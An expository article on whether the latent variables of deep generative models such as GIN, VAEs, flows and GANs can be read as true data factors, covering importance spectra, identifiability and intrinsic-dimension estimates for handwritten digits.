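# Can the latent variables of a deep generative model be read as real factors? Importance spectra, traversals, heatmaps and identifiability

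## What would it mean for a model to have found the factors behind its data?

A deep generative model is a neural network that learns from examples to produce new data of the same kind, for instance new faces from a collection of faces. Many of these models start from a vector of numbers, called latent variables, and turn each vector into one data point, such as an image. The latent variables are part of the model and are not observed in the data set. Training determines what each of them does, without anyone naming them.

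*An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (Kingma and Welling, 2019) describes a generative model as a simulation of how the real world produces the data, much as a meteorologist's equations simulate the weather. The comparison holds only in part, because pressure and temperature exist apart from the meteorologist's equations, whereas a latent variable can't be assumed at the outset to match anything outside the model. A true factor is a quantity that varied in the process that produced the data, such as the slant of digits. If a researcher moves one latent variable of a trained model and every digit leans further to the right, the researcher might conclude that the model has found slant. Whether that conclusion is sound matters to anyone who hopes to learn from a model what varies in data that nobody yet understands.

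### Handwritten digits as a test case

Digits make a convenient test because any reader can see roughly what varies in them. *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-Flow Networks (GIN)* (Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe, 2020) trained a generative model on EMNIST Digits and reported 22 meaningful latent variables. Cohen, Afshar and colleagues built that dataset, described in *EMNIST* (2017), from forms that Census employees and high-school students filled in by hand for NIST, the American standards institute. They started from black-and-white scans of 128 by 128 pixels, blurred each digit slightly, cut it out and centred it in a square as wide as its longer side. They then added a narrow border and shrank the image to 28 by 28 pixels in 256 shades of grey. The dataset has 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images, with equal numbers of each digit. MNIST, an older and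 better-known dataset in the same format, has 60,000 training images.

Cropping and centring remove most differences in position and overall size, so a model can find little trace of those factors in the images, however real they were on the form. The set labels each image only with the digit it shows, so it has no measurements of slant or stroke thickness to compare with a latent variable. Sorrenson and colleagues used the digit label as a conditioning variable, meaning that it is observed with each data point and the distribution of the latent variables depends on it. In their model, sevens and twos form differently placed clouds in the space of latent variables.

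### Decoders, encoders and two kinds of model

The decoder maps latent variables to data, and the encoder maps data back to latent variables. For a 28 by 28 image, the decoder has 784 outputs, one per pixel. Its partial derivatives form a matrix, the Jacobian, with one row for each pixel and one column for each latent variable. Column 3 lists how fast each pixel brightens or darkens when latent variable 3 rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Because the decoder is nonlinear, the column changes from one digit to the next, so a variable that tilts a 7 may affect a 0 differently.

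The encoder of a variational autoencoder (VAE) produces a mean and a spread for each latent variable, and the decoder reconstructs the image from values drawn at random from these distributions. An ordinary autoencoder instead compresses each image to one code, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) explains that nothing then stops the codes from collapsing into isolated clusters with large empty regions between them. Ideally, training a VAE would maximise the probability that the model assigns to the data, but it is not feasible to integrate over every latent vector that might have produced an image. Training therefore maximises a lower bound on the logarithm of this probability, called the evidence lower bound. One part of the bound rewards accurate reconstruction, and the other penalises the encoder when its output strays from a simple fixed distribution, usually a standard Gaussian.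 The designer of a VAE chooses the number of latent variables in advance.

A normalizing flow must have as many latent variables as its data has dimensions, because it is an invertible network whose encoder is the decoder run backwards (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019, *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*). A flow for 28 by 28 images has 784 latent variables, so anyone who claims it has found a few factors has to explain what the other variables do. Invertibility also lets a flow give an exact probability density. The density at an image x is the density at its latent vector z divided by the absolute value of the determinant of the decoder's Jacobian, p(x) = p(z) / |det J(z)|. The determinant measures how much the decoder stretches volume near z. If the decoder doubles a small volume, the same probability spreads over twice the space and the density halves.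 In a volume-preserving flow the determinant is constant, and Sorrenson and colleagues fix it at one in their General Incompressible-flow Network (GIN). Papamakarios and colleagues dislike the word "latent" for flows, since each image determines its vector completely and nothing stays hidden, but researchers who look for factors in flows use it anyway.

### Data near a surface of few dimensions

An image of 784 pixels is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and nearly all of that space is visual noise. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) observes that random pixel values would in practice never form a natural image, yet one can always deform a natural image slightly to get another. Natural images therefore form a very thin but smooth set. Under the manifold hypothesis, such data lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold,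 which is a generalised surface. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux, 2025) defines the intrinsic dimension as the number of coordinates needed to describe the neighbourhood of any point on the manifold. A sheet of paper rolled into a tube has intrinsic dimension two, although it sits in three-dimensional space.

One way to estimate this number is to count each point's neighbours. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of data points inside it if the data lie on a curve, quadruples that number if they lie on a surface, and multiplies it by 2 to the power d in d dimensions. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used an estimator based on this principle in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They estimated that MNIST has 7 to 13 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used, and that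 ImageNet, whose photographs have 150,528 pixel values each, has 26 to 43. They also tested the estimator on artificial images from a generator with only ten free latent variables, and the estimate settled near ten. *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026) collects further results for MNIST, including an estimate of nine and an autoencoder that reconstructed the digits accurately from five numbers.

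Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, are more sceptical. They call the hypothesis still debated and show that the common estimators underestimate the true dimension by more as it grows. They also cite evidence that images of different classes, such as different digits, lie on separate manifolds, each with its own dimension. Noise, by contrast, raised the estimates of all eight methods that Bi and Lafaye De Micheaux tested. For digits, then, it seems safe to believe that the dimension is far below 784, but not to trust any particular value.

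Even an exact value of the dimension would give only the number of coordinates, not which coordinates to use. The Earth's surface has two dimensions, for example, but a navigator can fix a ship's position either by latitude and longitude or by its distances from two ports.

### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) is the oldest way of choosing coordinates by their importance. It finds the direction along which the data vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to the first, and so on. In an invented example, someone measures the height and width of four handwritten zeros in millimetres and subtracts the average of each, which leaves the pairs (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

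The variance of the heights is (9 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 5, and the widths have the same variance. The covariance, which is the average product of height and width, is (9 + 9 − 1 − 1) / 4 = 4. The covariance matrix therefore has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5). PCA uses its eigenvectors, the directions that the matrix stretches without turning. Multiplying the matrix by (1, 1) gives (9, 9), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 9. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, −1), so that is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) shows that the variance along an eigenvector equals its eigenvalue. *Principal Component Analysis for Multivariate Extremes* (2026) gives the usual measure of a direction's importance, which is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The direction (1, 1), in which zeros grow taller and wider together, might be called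 size and accounts for 90% of the variance. The direction (1, −1), from short and wide to tall and narrow, might be called elongation and accounts for the other 10%.

PCA works the same way on images, with 784 directions, and a plot of the variances in descending order shows how quickly the directions become less important. But PCA cannot follow a curved surface. When a stroke gradually leans over, one pixel after another darkens and then lightens again, so the image traces a curved path through pixel space that no single straight direction can capture.

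Deep models can fit curved data, and researchers have adapted PCA's ranking to them as the importance spectrum, a plot of all latent variables sorted by a score meant to measure how much each matters. Sorrenson and colleagues argue that PCA only rotates the data, which preserves volume, so a deep model that also preserves volume should keep PCA's link between a variable's standard deviation and its importance. Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, also start from PCA but use a different score. They note that a normalizing flow reduces to PCA for Gaussian data.

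### Three claims that can come apart

A statement such as "the model found 22 factors" contains several claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a model has found the factors behind its data implies, first, that a few variables account for nearly everything that matters in the output and the rest carry noise. Researchers support this claim with the importance spectrum, especially when it has a knee, a sharp drop that they take as the border between factors and noise.

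The statement also implies that each of those variables has one effect that a person can recognize and name, such as "slant" or "height". The evidence for this is visual. A conditional traversal is a row of images generated by varying one latent variable while holding the others at their mean for a given digit. A pixel-difference heatmap condenses such a row into one picture of where the pixels changed.

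The boldest implication is that the variables match the true factors, the quantities that varied when people wrote the digits. No plot measures this on EMNIST, since nobody recorded the true factors. Sorrenson and colleagues argue for it indirectly. In their theory, the variables match the true factors if the process behind the data meets certain assumptions, and they take the readable, detailed variables they found as a sign that it approximately does. Galperin and Köthe measure whether a few variables dominate and whether the variables act independently of one another, but they say that the match with the true factors is beyond the scope of their work.

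The four zeros show why the claims need separating. Size and elongation describe them exactly, and both are readable. If the two directions are turned by 20 degrees, two variables still suffice, but each now mixes size with elongation, and few people could name either. So a model can use few variables without those variables being readable. If the directions are turned by 45 degrees instead, they become height and width, which are also readable. Both pairs fit the four points exactly, so we can't tell from the points which pair the writers varied. PCA picks size and elongation because the method requires uncorrelated directions at right angles, and its choice is therefore not evidence about handwriting.

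### Identifiability

Identifiability would close this gap. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, call a model identifiable if two different settings of its parameters can never produce the same distribution of data. They use a simulated coin as an example of a model that is not identifiable. A computer draws a hidden number from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is positive. The chance of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2 gives heads about 69% of the time, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 20. We therefore can't distinguish these two settings, however many tosses we observe.

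For latent variables the strict definition asks too much, since nobody minds whether slant comes third or seventh in the list, or whether its unit is degrees or radians. The useful version permits such harmless changes. Take two models of the same family with data distributions p and p′, and let z and z′ be the latent vectors that they assign to the same data point x. The latent variables are identifiable if

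p(x) = p′(x) for every x implies zᵢ = aᵢ · z′ⱼ + bᵢ for every i, with j = π(i).

Here π is a reordering of the variables, and the constants aᵢ (never zero) and bᵢ rescale and shift each variable separately. The formula does not allow a variable in one model to be a blend of two variables in the other. Size and elongation are blends of height and width, so a model that permits both descriptions of the zeros fails the test.

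If the process that produced the data belongs to the same family, it can take the place of the second model. A trained model that reproduces the data distribution exactly must then contain the true factors, up to order and scale. Each condition in that argument can fail. Real handwriting may not belong to the family, and a finite set of images never determines the distribution exactly. Very general nonlinear models are not identifiable, and theorists have proved identifiability only under added assumptions, such as a suitable conditioning variable. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that identifiability is a property of the model and not of the estimation method, so better training cannot supply it, and they consider it futile to interpret the quantities in a model that lacks it. Spectra, traversals and heatmaps cannot show on their own that a model has found the true factors, because they describe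 only one trained model, and identifiability concerns what a second model that fits the data equally well would contain.

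## How many latent variables does a trained model use?

The score used in an importance spectrum differs between model families, because each family makes different quantities available. Sorrenson and colleagues used the simplest score, the standard deviation of each latent variable, and designed GIN so that this score would make sense.

### GIN's layers and its loss

GIN is a stack of coupling layers, a component it shares with RealNVP, an earlier normalizing flow. A coupling layer splits its input x into two parts, A and B. Part A passes through unchanged, and the layer uses it to stretch and shift part B:

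y_A = x_A

y_B = x_B · exp(s(x_A)) + t(x_A)

A neural network computes the log scales s and the shifts t from part A. The layer leaves part A unchanged, so one can recompute s and t from the output and undo the step even if the network is not invertible. The logarithm of the layer's Jacobian determinant is the sum of its log scales.

In RealNVP that sum can take any value. GIN computes all but one of the log scales freely and sets the last to minus the sum of the others, so they add up to zero and the determinant is one. For example, if part B is (3, 5), the log scales are log 2 and −log 2, and the shifts are 1 and 0, then the layer doubles 3 and adds 1 to get 7, and halves 5 to get 2.5. A GIN layer can stretch one direction only by squeezing another. NICE, an older volume-preserving flow, is less flexible because it sets every log scale to zero and can only shift.

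The network for EMNIST has eight convolutional blocks followed by two fully connected ones, with about 2.6 million adjustable weights in all. In its latent space every digit has its own Gaussian distribution, so the ten digits together form a mixture of ten Gaussians. For digit u, latent variable i has mean μᵢ(u) and standard deviation σᵢ(u), and the variables are independent of one another. Training minimises the average, over all images x with labels u, of

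L = (1/n) Σᵢ [ (zᵢ − μᵢ(u))² / (2σᵢ(u)²) + log σᵢ(u) ],

where z is the latent vector of x and n is the number of latent variables. Up to constants, this is the negative log-likelihood of the data. The usual term for the Jacobian determinant drops out, since the logarithm of one is zero.

Sorrenson and colleagues recompute the means and standard deviations from each batch of images. The first term in the brackets then averages one half whatever the network does, so training can lower the loss only by making the standard deviations smaller. An unconstrained network could do this without end by shrinking all latent vectors towards a point, but GIN has to preserve volume. The sum of the logarithms of the standard deviations therefore has a lower limit for a given data distribution, which the network reaches when the latent vectors of each digit follow a Gaussian distribution with independent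 variables.

### The argument from PCA

Sorrenson and colleagues justify ranking latent variables by standard deviation with an analogy to PCA, which, like their model, preserves volume. In a Gaussian cloud with independent variables, the surfaces of equal probability are ellipsoids whose axis lengths are proportional to the standard deviations. PCA rotates such an ellipsoid without deforming it, so a long axis in latent space is also a long axis in the data.

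Preserving volume is a weaker condition than rotating, however, because a volume-preserving map can change lengths as long as the product of its stretches is one. A decoder could stretch one latent variable tenfold and squeeze another tenfold. If their standard deviations are 0.1 and 10, both cause the same variation in the data, yet the second is a hundred times larger in the spectrum. GIN's loss does not penalize this, since log 0.1 + log 10 is zero, the same as for two standard deviations of one.

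Chen and Fuge (2024), in *Compressing Latent Space via Least Volume*, give a condition under which standard deviations are safer to use. They train an ordinary autoencoder with a penalty on the product of the latent standard deviations, which pushes as many of them as possible towards zero. Because the encoder could otherwise shrink every variable and the decoder magnify them all again, they also cap the decoder's Lipschitz constant K, the largest factor by which it can magnify a distance. They prove that fixing a set of variables at their means then adds at most K · √(Σσᵢ²) to the reconstruction error, where the sum is over the fixed variables. With K = 1, fixing ten variables whose standard deviations are 0.01 adds at most about 0.03 to the error.

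The guarantee covers only the variables with small standard deviations. Chen and Fuge point out that a variable with a large standard deviation can still have a trivial effect on the data, although they expect the penalty to make this rare. GIN has no cap on K, so its ranking relies on the looser analogy with PCA. Galperin and Köthe have since retested the ranking with a score that takes the decoder into account.

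### Two variables found among ten

Sorrenson and colleagues first tested GIN on artificial data whose true latent variables they knew. They drew two-dimensional points from five Gaussian clusters, with means between −5 and 5 and variances between 0.5 and 3. They then added eight noise variables at a hundredth of the scale of these two informative ones, and passed all ten through a RealNVP network with random weights, which mixed them so thoroughly that no linear method could separate them.

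GIN was trained only on the mixed data and the cluster labels. With 100,000 points, two of its ten latent variables had large standard deviations and the other eight had small ones, and the two with large standard deviations reproduced the original clusters. The test also worked with three clusters instead of five, but it failed with 10,000 points. Success depended on the clusters overlapping enough and on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. When the steps were too small, the model tended to split one true variable into several latent ones.

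The result shows that a knee can mark the right number of factors in a strongly nonlinear problem. But the test had two advantages that handwriting lacks: the network that scrambled the data had the same kind and number of layers as GIN, and the noise was far weaker than the signal.

### The knee in EMNIST

For EMNIST, Sorrenson and colleagues trained GIN on the full training set and sorted the 784 standard deviations. They added a little Gaussian noise to the images at every training step, so the network had something to encode even in pixels that are otherwise constant. The sorted curve has a sharp knee. The PCA spectrum they plotted beside it has none, as expected of a linear method on curved data. The comparison is a little loose because they ran PCA on MNIST, not EMNIST.

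Sorrenson and colleagues set the cut-off at 22 variables mainly because changing any later one made no visible difference to the generated digits. They describe the first eight variables as global, affecting all digits more or less equally, and the other 14 as local. The count therefore depends on a judgement by eye as well as a ranking, and could miss a very faint factor. It is also well above the 7 to 13 dimensions that Pope and colleagues estimated for MNIST. EMNIST is larger and may contain rarer variations, which could explain the difference, but the splitting seen in the artificial test could also have inflated the count.

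### Flows ranked by the decoder

Most normalizing flows use a standard Gaussian in latent space. All their latent variables then have a standard deviation of one, which makes a ranking by standard deviation impossible. Galperin and Köthe (2026), in *From Core to Detail*, rank them by how strongly the decoder responds. Their score, the manifold entropy of latent variable i, is

Hᵢ = ½(1 + log 2π) + average of log ‖Jᵢ(z)‖,

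where ‖Jᵢ(z)‖ is the length of column i of the decoder's Jacobian and the average runs over latent vectors z. If a small step in variable i changes the image twice as much as before, its entropy rises by log 2, or about 0.69.

For an ordinary flow this score is of no use. When Galperin and Köthe trained one on CelebA, a collection of photographs of faces, the entropy spread evenly over all 2,352 variables. A standard Gaussian looks the same from every angle, so one can rotate the latent space without changing the generated images, and nothing in training favours one set of axes over another. They therefore add a penalty,

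Σᵢ log ‖Jᵢ‖ − log |det J|,

which is zero only if the columns of the Jacobian stand at right angles to one another. Two columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) incur no penalty, while (1, 0) and (1, 1) incur log √2, or about 0.35. To keep the cost down, they estimate the sum from one randomly chosen column per image, and a training step then takes two and a half times as long as for an ordinary flow. With the penalty, the model, which they call an entropy-ordered flow, concentrated the entropy of the faces in a few hundred variables.

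After those few hundred variables, the curve flattens at a level that one can calculate. Galperin and Köthe add noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the training images, and a variable that encodes only this noise has an entropy of about −1.58. Variables above this cut-off carry more than noise. The count therefore depends on the noise level, since any real variation weaker than the noise can't be distinguished from it. Galperin and Köthe accordingly describe a model's intrinsic dimension as limited by the accuracy of the measurement.

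They also tested the method on dSprites and Shapes3D, two sets of computer-drawn images that vary in a handful of known factors, such as position or colour. On both, the entropy dropped to the noise level at a sharp knee close to the true number of factors, but the variables before the knee matched the factors poorly. One measure of this match, the mutual information gap, compares how much information the best and second-best latent variables hold about each factor. It is one when a single variable holds all the information about each factor and zero when two share it equally. The entropy-ordered flow, with the setting that worked best on faces, scored 0.14 on dSprites and 0.15 on Shapes3D. A model can use about the right number of variables and still spread each factor over several of them.

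Work on entropy-ordered flows has not settled how many latent variables a model uses for handwritten digits. Galperin and Köthe explain that a flow has difficulty mapping separate clusters of data, such as the ten digits, onto a single Gaussian, and that their penalty makes it harder for the flow to learn the distortions this mapping requires. GIN avoids this problem by using a separate Gaussian for each digit.

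### How a VAE switches variables off

A VAE's training penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the encoder's output from the fixed distribution, is a sum with one term for each latent variable, so it supplies an importance score without further work. If the encoder gives variable i a mean μᵢ and a standard deviation σᵢ, and the fixed distribution is a standard Gaussian, the term is

KLᵢ = ½ (μᵢ² + σᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²).

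If the encoder gives a latent variable mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, the variable's KL term is zero and it carries no information about the image. The term rises to about 2.3 nats for an image where the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 0.1. A researcher averages each variable's KL term over the data and sorts the averages. The sorted values should show a knee, or sharp bend, that separates the variables that carry information from the unused ones.

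Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, explain that when a VAE does not need a variable, the encoder fills it with random noise from the standard Gaussian and the decoder learns to ignore it. When the decoder does need a variable, the encoder shrinks the noise so that the value gets through precisely. This suggests an even simpler count, in which a variable is active if the encoder's variance for it is near zero and inactive if the variance is near one. Koehler, Mehta and colleagues (2021), in *Variational autoencoders in the presence of low-dimensional data*, set the threshold at 0.1 and found that its exact value hardly mattered, because the variances tended to fall either below 0.1 or above 0.5.

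### When the number of active variables is right

Zheng, He and colleagues (2023) proved in *Learning Manifold Dimensions with Conditional Variational Autoencoders* that the number of active latent variables can equal the true dimension of the data. If the data have d dimensions but lie exactly on a smooth surface of r dimensions, and the VAE has at least r latent variables, then the best possible VAE has exactly r active variables.

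The proof depends on the decoder's noise variance γ, which the VAE learns. As reconstructions improve, γ shrinks towards zero and the loss falls roughly like (d − r) · log γ. With fewer than r active variables, the model cannot reconstruct the data fully, and dividing the remaining error by a tiny γ makes the loss grow without bound. Each unnecessary active variable also raises the loss, because the encoder must make that variable's noise tiny, which increases the KL penalty. For images of 784 pixels (d) on a ten-dimensional surface (r), the factor in front of log γ is 774 with ten active variables and 773 with eleven. Since log γ tends to minus infinity, the model with ten has the lower loss.

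A conditional VAE also receives a conditioning variable, such as the digit label, so its latent variables don't need to encode that information. Zheng and colleagues prove that if the condition determines t of the r dimensions, the best model uses r − t active variables. In their experiment with ten-dimensional artificial data, they gave the models 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 of the dimensions, and the trained models used 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1 latent variables. The count therefore measures the variation that remains once the condition is known. GIN's 22 variables likewise describe differences among images of the same digit, not the choice of digit.

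Both theorems concern the best possible model, and training may not find it. Zheng and colleagues trained ordinary VAEs on artificial data with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 true dimensions. When the data were embedded in 20 or 30 dimensions, the number of active variables was always correct. When they were embedded in only ten, the VAEs had seven active variables instead of eight, and eight instead of ten. The starting value of γ mattered even more. On a single dataset with ten true dimensions, a VAE that started from a very small γ had ten active variables, but the number fell to nine, eight, three and finally one as the researchers raised the starting value.

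Koehler and colleagues found that trained models can also use too many latent variables. They proved that training a linear model leads to the right dimension if it converges. For nonlinear models, they constructed solutions that use too many variables and still drive the loss to minus infinity, and showed that training often ends in one of these. On one artificial dataset with seven dimensions, a VAE with 24 latent variables had eight active ones on average. Its reconstructions were nearly perfect, but its generated points did not lie on the original surface. On points from an ordinary sphere, whose surface has two dimensions, VAEs used three to five variables.

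The theorem of Zheng and colleagues covers only surfaces that can be flattened smoothly onto ordinary space. A sphere cannot be flattened this way, so it does not contradict the theorem. Representing a sphere without tearing it takes at least three latent variables, so the count of three is reasonable but the count of five is not. The seven-dimensional dataset can be flattened, and its extra variable is a failure of training. When Koehler and colleagues stopped the decoder's variance from becoming too small, the count was correct for that kind of dataset but not for the sphere.

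A single count may also be the wrong thing to look for, since a handwritten 1 plausibly needs fewer variables than an 8. Lu and colleagues argue that an ordinary VAE nevertheless tends to use the same set for every image. The decoder gives an inactive variable a weight of zero to keep noise out of its reconstructions, and the variable can then no longer be used for any image. Zheng and colleagues saw this effect on data made of five surfaces with one to five dimensions. A conditional VAE with an ordinary decoder used four variables for each surface. It used the correct numbers only with an added attention layer, which lets the decoder switch variables on and off for each data point. Lu and colleagues propose a simpler remedy that needs no label. They multiply each latent value by 1 − σ before passing it to the decoder. This reduces the noise of an inactive variable to zero and leaves active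 variables almost unchanged.

### Pruning variables by relevance

Automatic relevance determination is an older method for choosing the number of variables from the data. *Automatic Relevance Determination For Deep Generative Models* (2015) describes it as placing a prior that favours zero on the weights attached to each latent variable, so that unnecessary variables drop out. Saha, Joshi and Whitaker (2025), in *ARD-VAE*, apply the idea to the latent variables themselves. Their VAE compares each variable with a Gaussian whose variance is learned separately for that variable rather than fixed at one. In practice, this variance is the mean square of the variable's values over about 10,000 training images, and they update it after every pass through the data. Unneeded variables end up with low variances.

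These low variances are not zero, however, and they differ enough to make a fixed cut-off unreliable. Saha and colleagues therefore multiply each variance by the squared length of the variable's Jacobian column, averaged over about 100 images. For a linear decoder, this product is exactly the variance that the latent variable causes in the image. The product accounts for both the variable's spread and the decoder's response to it. GIN's score uses only the spread, and manifold entropy uses only the response, which is enough when all spreads are equal. Saha and colleagues then keep the highest-scoring variables that together make up 99% of the total, so they can count variables even when the sorted scores have no visible knee.

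On dSprites and Shapes3D, which the paper counts as having six factors each, models that started with ten latent variables kept an average of 5.8 and 6.4, respectively, over five training runs. The mutual information gaps were 0.22 and 0.52, so here too, keeping about the right number of variables did not guarantee that they matched the factors cleanly. *VSCOUT* (2026), a more recent method for detecting outliers in monitoring data, uses ARD-VAE as its first step and finds three relevant variables in both of its examples.

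For handwritten digits, where the true number is unknown, the counts disagree:

| Source | Model and setting | Variables in use |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | VAE with 16 latent variables | 12 |
| | VAE with 32 latent variables | 13 |
| | The same, but the encoder's noise may be correlated | 8 |
| | Conditional VAE with 32 latent variables, given the digit label | 12 |
| Saha and colleagues | ARD-VAE with 16 latent variables | 12.8 |
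| | ARD-VAE with 64 latent variables | 12.4 |
| | ARD-VAE with 16, second network design | 8.0 |
| | ARD-VAE with 16, third network design | 14.6 |
| Sorrenson and colleagues | GIN, on EMNIST instead of MNIST | 22 |

Saha and colleagues stress that their count barely depends on the initial number of latent variables, and the table supports this. They also call the method resilient to the choice of network, which is fair in the sense that training succeeds with each design, but the count nearly doubles from one design to another. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, changing the encoder's last layer lowered the count from 13 to 8 and also improved the reconstructions. Each count therefore seems best read as the number of latent variables that one particular model needed to reproduce the digits to a certain accuracy, not as the number of factors in handwriting.

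### Spectra of directions in GANs

A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator that turns random latent vectors into images and a second network that learns to tell these images from real ones. It has no encoder or likelihood, so the scores must come from the generator's Jacobian. Researchers usually sort the Jacobian's singular values, which measure how strongly the generator stretches small steps in a set of perpendicular latent directions.

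These directions may not match the latent variables. Suppose a generator has two latent variables and two pixels, and its Jacobian has columns (3, 1) and (1, 3). Both columns have length √10, so the two variables look equally important. But the singular values are 4 and 2, because increasing both variables equally changes the image twice as much as increasing one and decreasing the other by the same amount. A knee in the singular values therefore indicates how many directions matter near one latent vector, but not which individual latent variables matter.

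*On Noise Injection in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) proves that, at almost every point, the dimension of the set of generated images equals the rank of the Jacobian. The rank is the number of singular values above zero. In trained networks few singular values are exactly zero, so one has to decide which are small enough to ignore. *Latent Geometry and Memorization in Generative Models* (2017) averaged the 20 largest singular values over 1,000 training examples and found no significant values after the 14th. The values fell at different rates around individual examples from four different classes, which suggests that averaging can hide differences in dimension between classes.

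Later studies examined StyleGAN2, a GAN whose mapping network converts the random vector into an intermediate one, from which the rest of the model generates the image. *Do Not Escape From the Manifold* (2021) compared the singular values of the mapping network's Jacobian with those of a random matrix that had the same mean and standard deviation. This is a useful control because even a random matrix has larger and smaller singular values. The paper takes the sparsity of the mapping network's values as evidence that the intermediate vectors lie near a low-dimensional surface. *Analyzing the Latent Space of GAN through Local Dimension Estimation* (2022) separated the large, meaningful singular values at each point from the small ones that resemble noise, and counted the large ones.

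There is some evidence that the leading directions are also interpretable. *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications* (2021) examined the directions in which a small latent step changes the image most and found that they usually correspond to interpretable changes. The paper likens its method to a nonlinear PCA of the images. The method also shares PCA's weakness, because it ranks directions by the size of the change they cause, and a high-ranking direction may not match a single true factor.

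### Counting dimensions with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. Its random starting point has as many dimensions as the image, so there is no short list of latent variables to sort, but the model does contain information about the dimension of the surface on which the data lie. At each noisy image, the model estimates the score, a vector that points towards more probable images. Very close to the data surface, this vector points back towards the surface, almost at right angles to it.

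*Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (2022) uses this fact. The method makes 4d slightly noisy copies of one image with d pixels, computes the score vector at each copy and sorts the singular values of the resulting matrix. The large values correspond to directions that leave the surface, and the near-zero values to directions along it, so here the dimension of the data is the number of values after the drop. If an image with 784 pixels had 770 large values, the surface would have 14 dimensions at that point.

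The count depends on where one sees the drop in the singular values, and researchers have proposed different rules. *Losing dimensions* (2024) discards the first singular value, which is often unstable, and looks for the first place where the curve bends much more sharply than usual. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) reports that the largest gap between neighbouring values is less robust than the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest square. For the values 10, 10, 10, 1 and 1, the stable rank is 3.02 and the largest gap comes after the third value, so both rules give about three. For 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, the gaps are all equal, so none is largest, but the stable rank is 2.2.

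## Does a high place in the spectrum mean that a variable matters?

GIN's spectrum ranks latent variables by standard deviation, but the requirement that the network preserve volume is too weak to support this ranking. One can alter a trained GIN to reverse the order of its variables without changing its loss or any image it generates.

### Reversing the order at no cost

Suppose we multiply each latent variable i by a constant cᵢ after the encoder and divide it by cᵢ before the decoder. The two steps cancel, so the decoder produces the same images. If the constants multiply to one, the altered network also preserves volume.

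The mean of variable i is now cᵢμᵢ and its standard deviation is cᵢσᵢ. GIN's loss contains two terms for each variable. The first, (zᵢ − μᵢ)² / 2σᵢ², does not change, because cᵢ² appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The second, log σᵢ, changes by log cᵢ, but over all variables these changes sum to log(c₁ · c₂ · … · cₙ) = log 1 = 0, so the loss stays the same.

Take two variables with standard deviations 3 and 0.01, and suppose for simplicity that both columns of the decoder's Jacobian have length one. The constants 0.01 and 100 multiply to one and reverse the order:

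| | Standard deviation | Length of Jacobian column | Image change per standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable 1, before | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Variable 2, before | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Variable 1, after | 0.03 | 100 | 3 |
| Variable 2, after | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Variable 1 still causes 300 times as much change in the image as variable 2, but it now has the smaller standard deviation. A GIN layer can do this rescaling alone if both variables are in the part it scales, because log 0.01 and log 100 add up to zero. Training could therefore produce either version.

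Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Volume-Preserving Transformations*, reduce GIN's loss to a sum of the logarithms of the standard deviations. The loss therefore depends only on their product, so standard deviations of 3 and 0.01 give the same loss as 0.03 and 1. They also describe a rotation that can follow the rescaling. If the rescaling makes the Gaussian of one class round, the variables can be rotated without changing its shape, and each new variable is then a blend of the old ones. A second class whose variances are in different proportions rules out the rotation but not the rescaling.

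Even so, when Yang and colleagues trained GIN on the ones and sevens of MNIST, they showed the four variables with the highest standard deviations, because such variables are probably more meaningful. All four had interpretable effects, including rotation and thickness. Ranking variables this way can evidently find useful ones, but showing only the top four gives no information about the rest.

Identifiability would not remove this freedom, since it fixes the latent variables only up to scale. A model could represent each true factor with its own variable, and those variables could still appear in any order in the spectrum.

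PCA avoids the problem because it uses a rotation, so every column of its Jacobian has length one. GIN would too if the columns of its Jacobian all had the same length, but a determinant of one does not ensure this.

In the artificial test with two informative variables among ten, Sorrenson and colleagues nevertheless found the informative ones at the top. The loss would have permitted the reverse order there too, so the good result must come from the solutions that training tends to reach, perhaps because the network starts with moderate scales and nothing pushes them far from there. Nobody has proved that this tendency holds for handwriting.

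### A score that includes the decoder

In 2025, a year before their work on entropy-ordered flows, Galperin and Köthe used manifold entropy to test GIN's ranking. When one latent variable zᵢ varies over its distribution in the model and the others stay fixed, the generated images trace a curve in pixel space. The probability density along this curve is the density of zᵢ divided by ‖Jᵢ‖, the length of the i-th column of the decoder's Jacobian, because stretching the curve spreads the same probability over a greater length. The manifold entropy is the entropy of this density, averaged over the settings of the other variables. It is roughly the logarithm of the length of the curve that the variable covers.

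The formula for entropy-ordered flows assumes a standard deviation of one. GIN's variables have different standard deviations, and for a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σᵢ the definition adds the term log σᵢ:

Hᵢ = ½(1 + log 2π) + log σᵢ + average of log ‖Jᵢ(z)‖.

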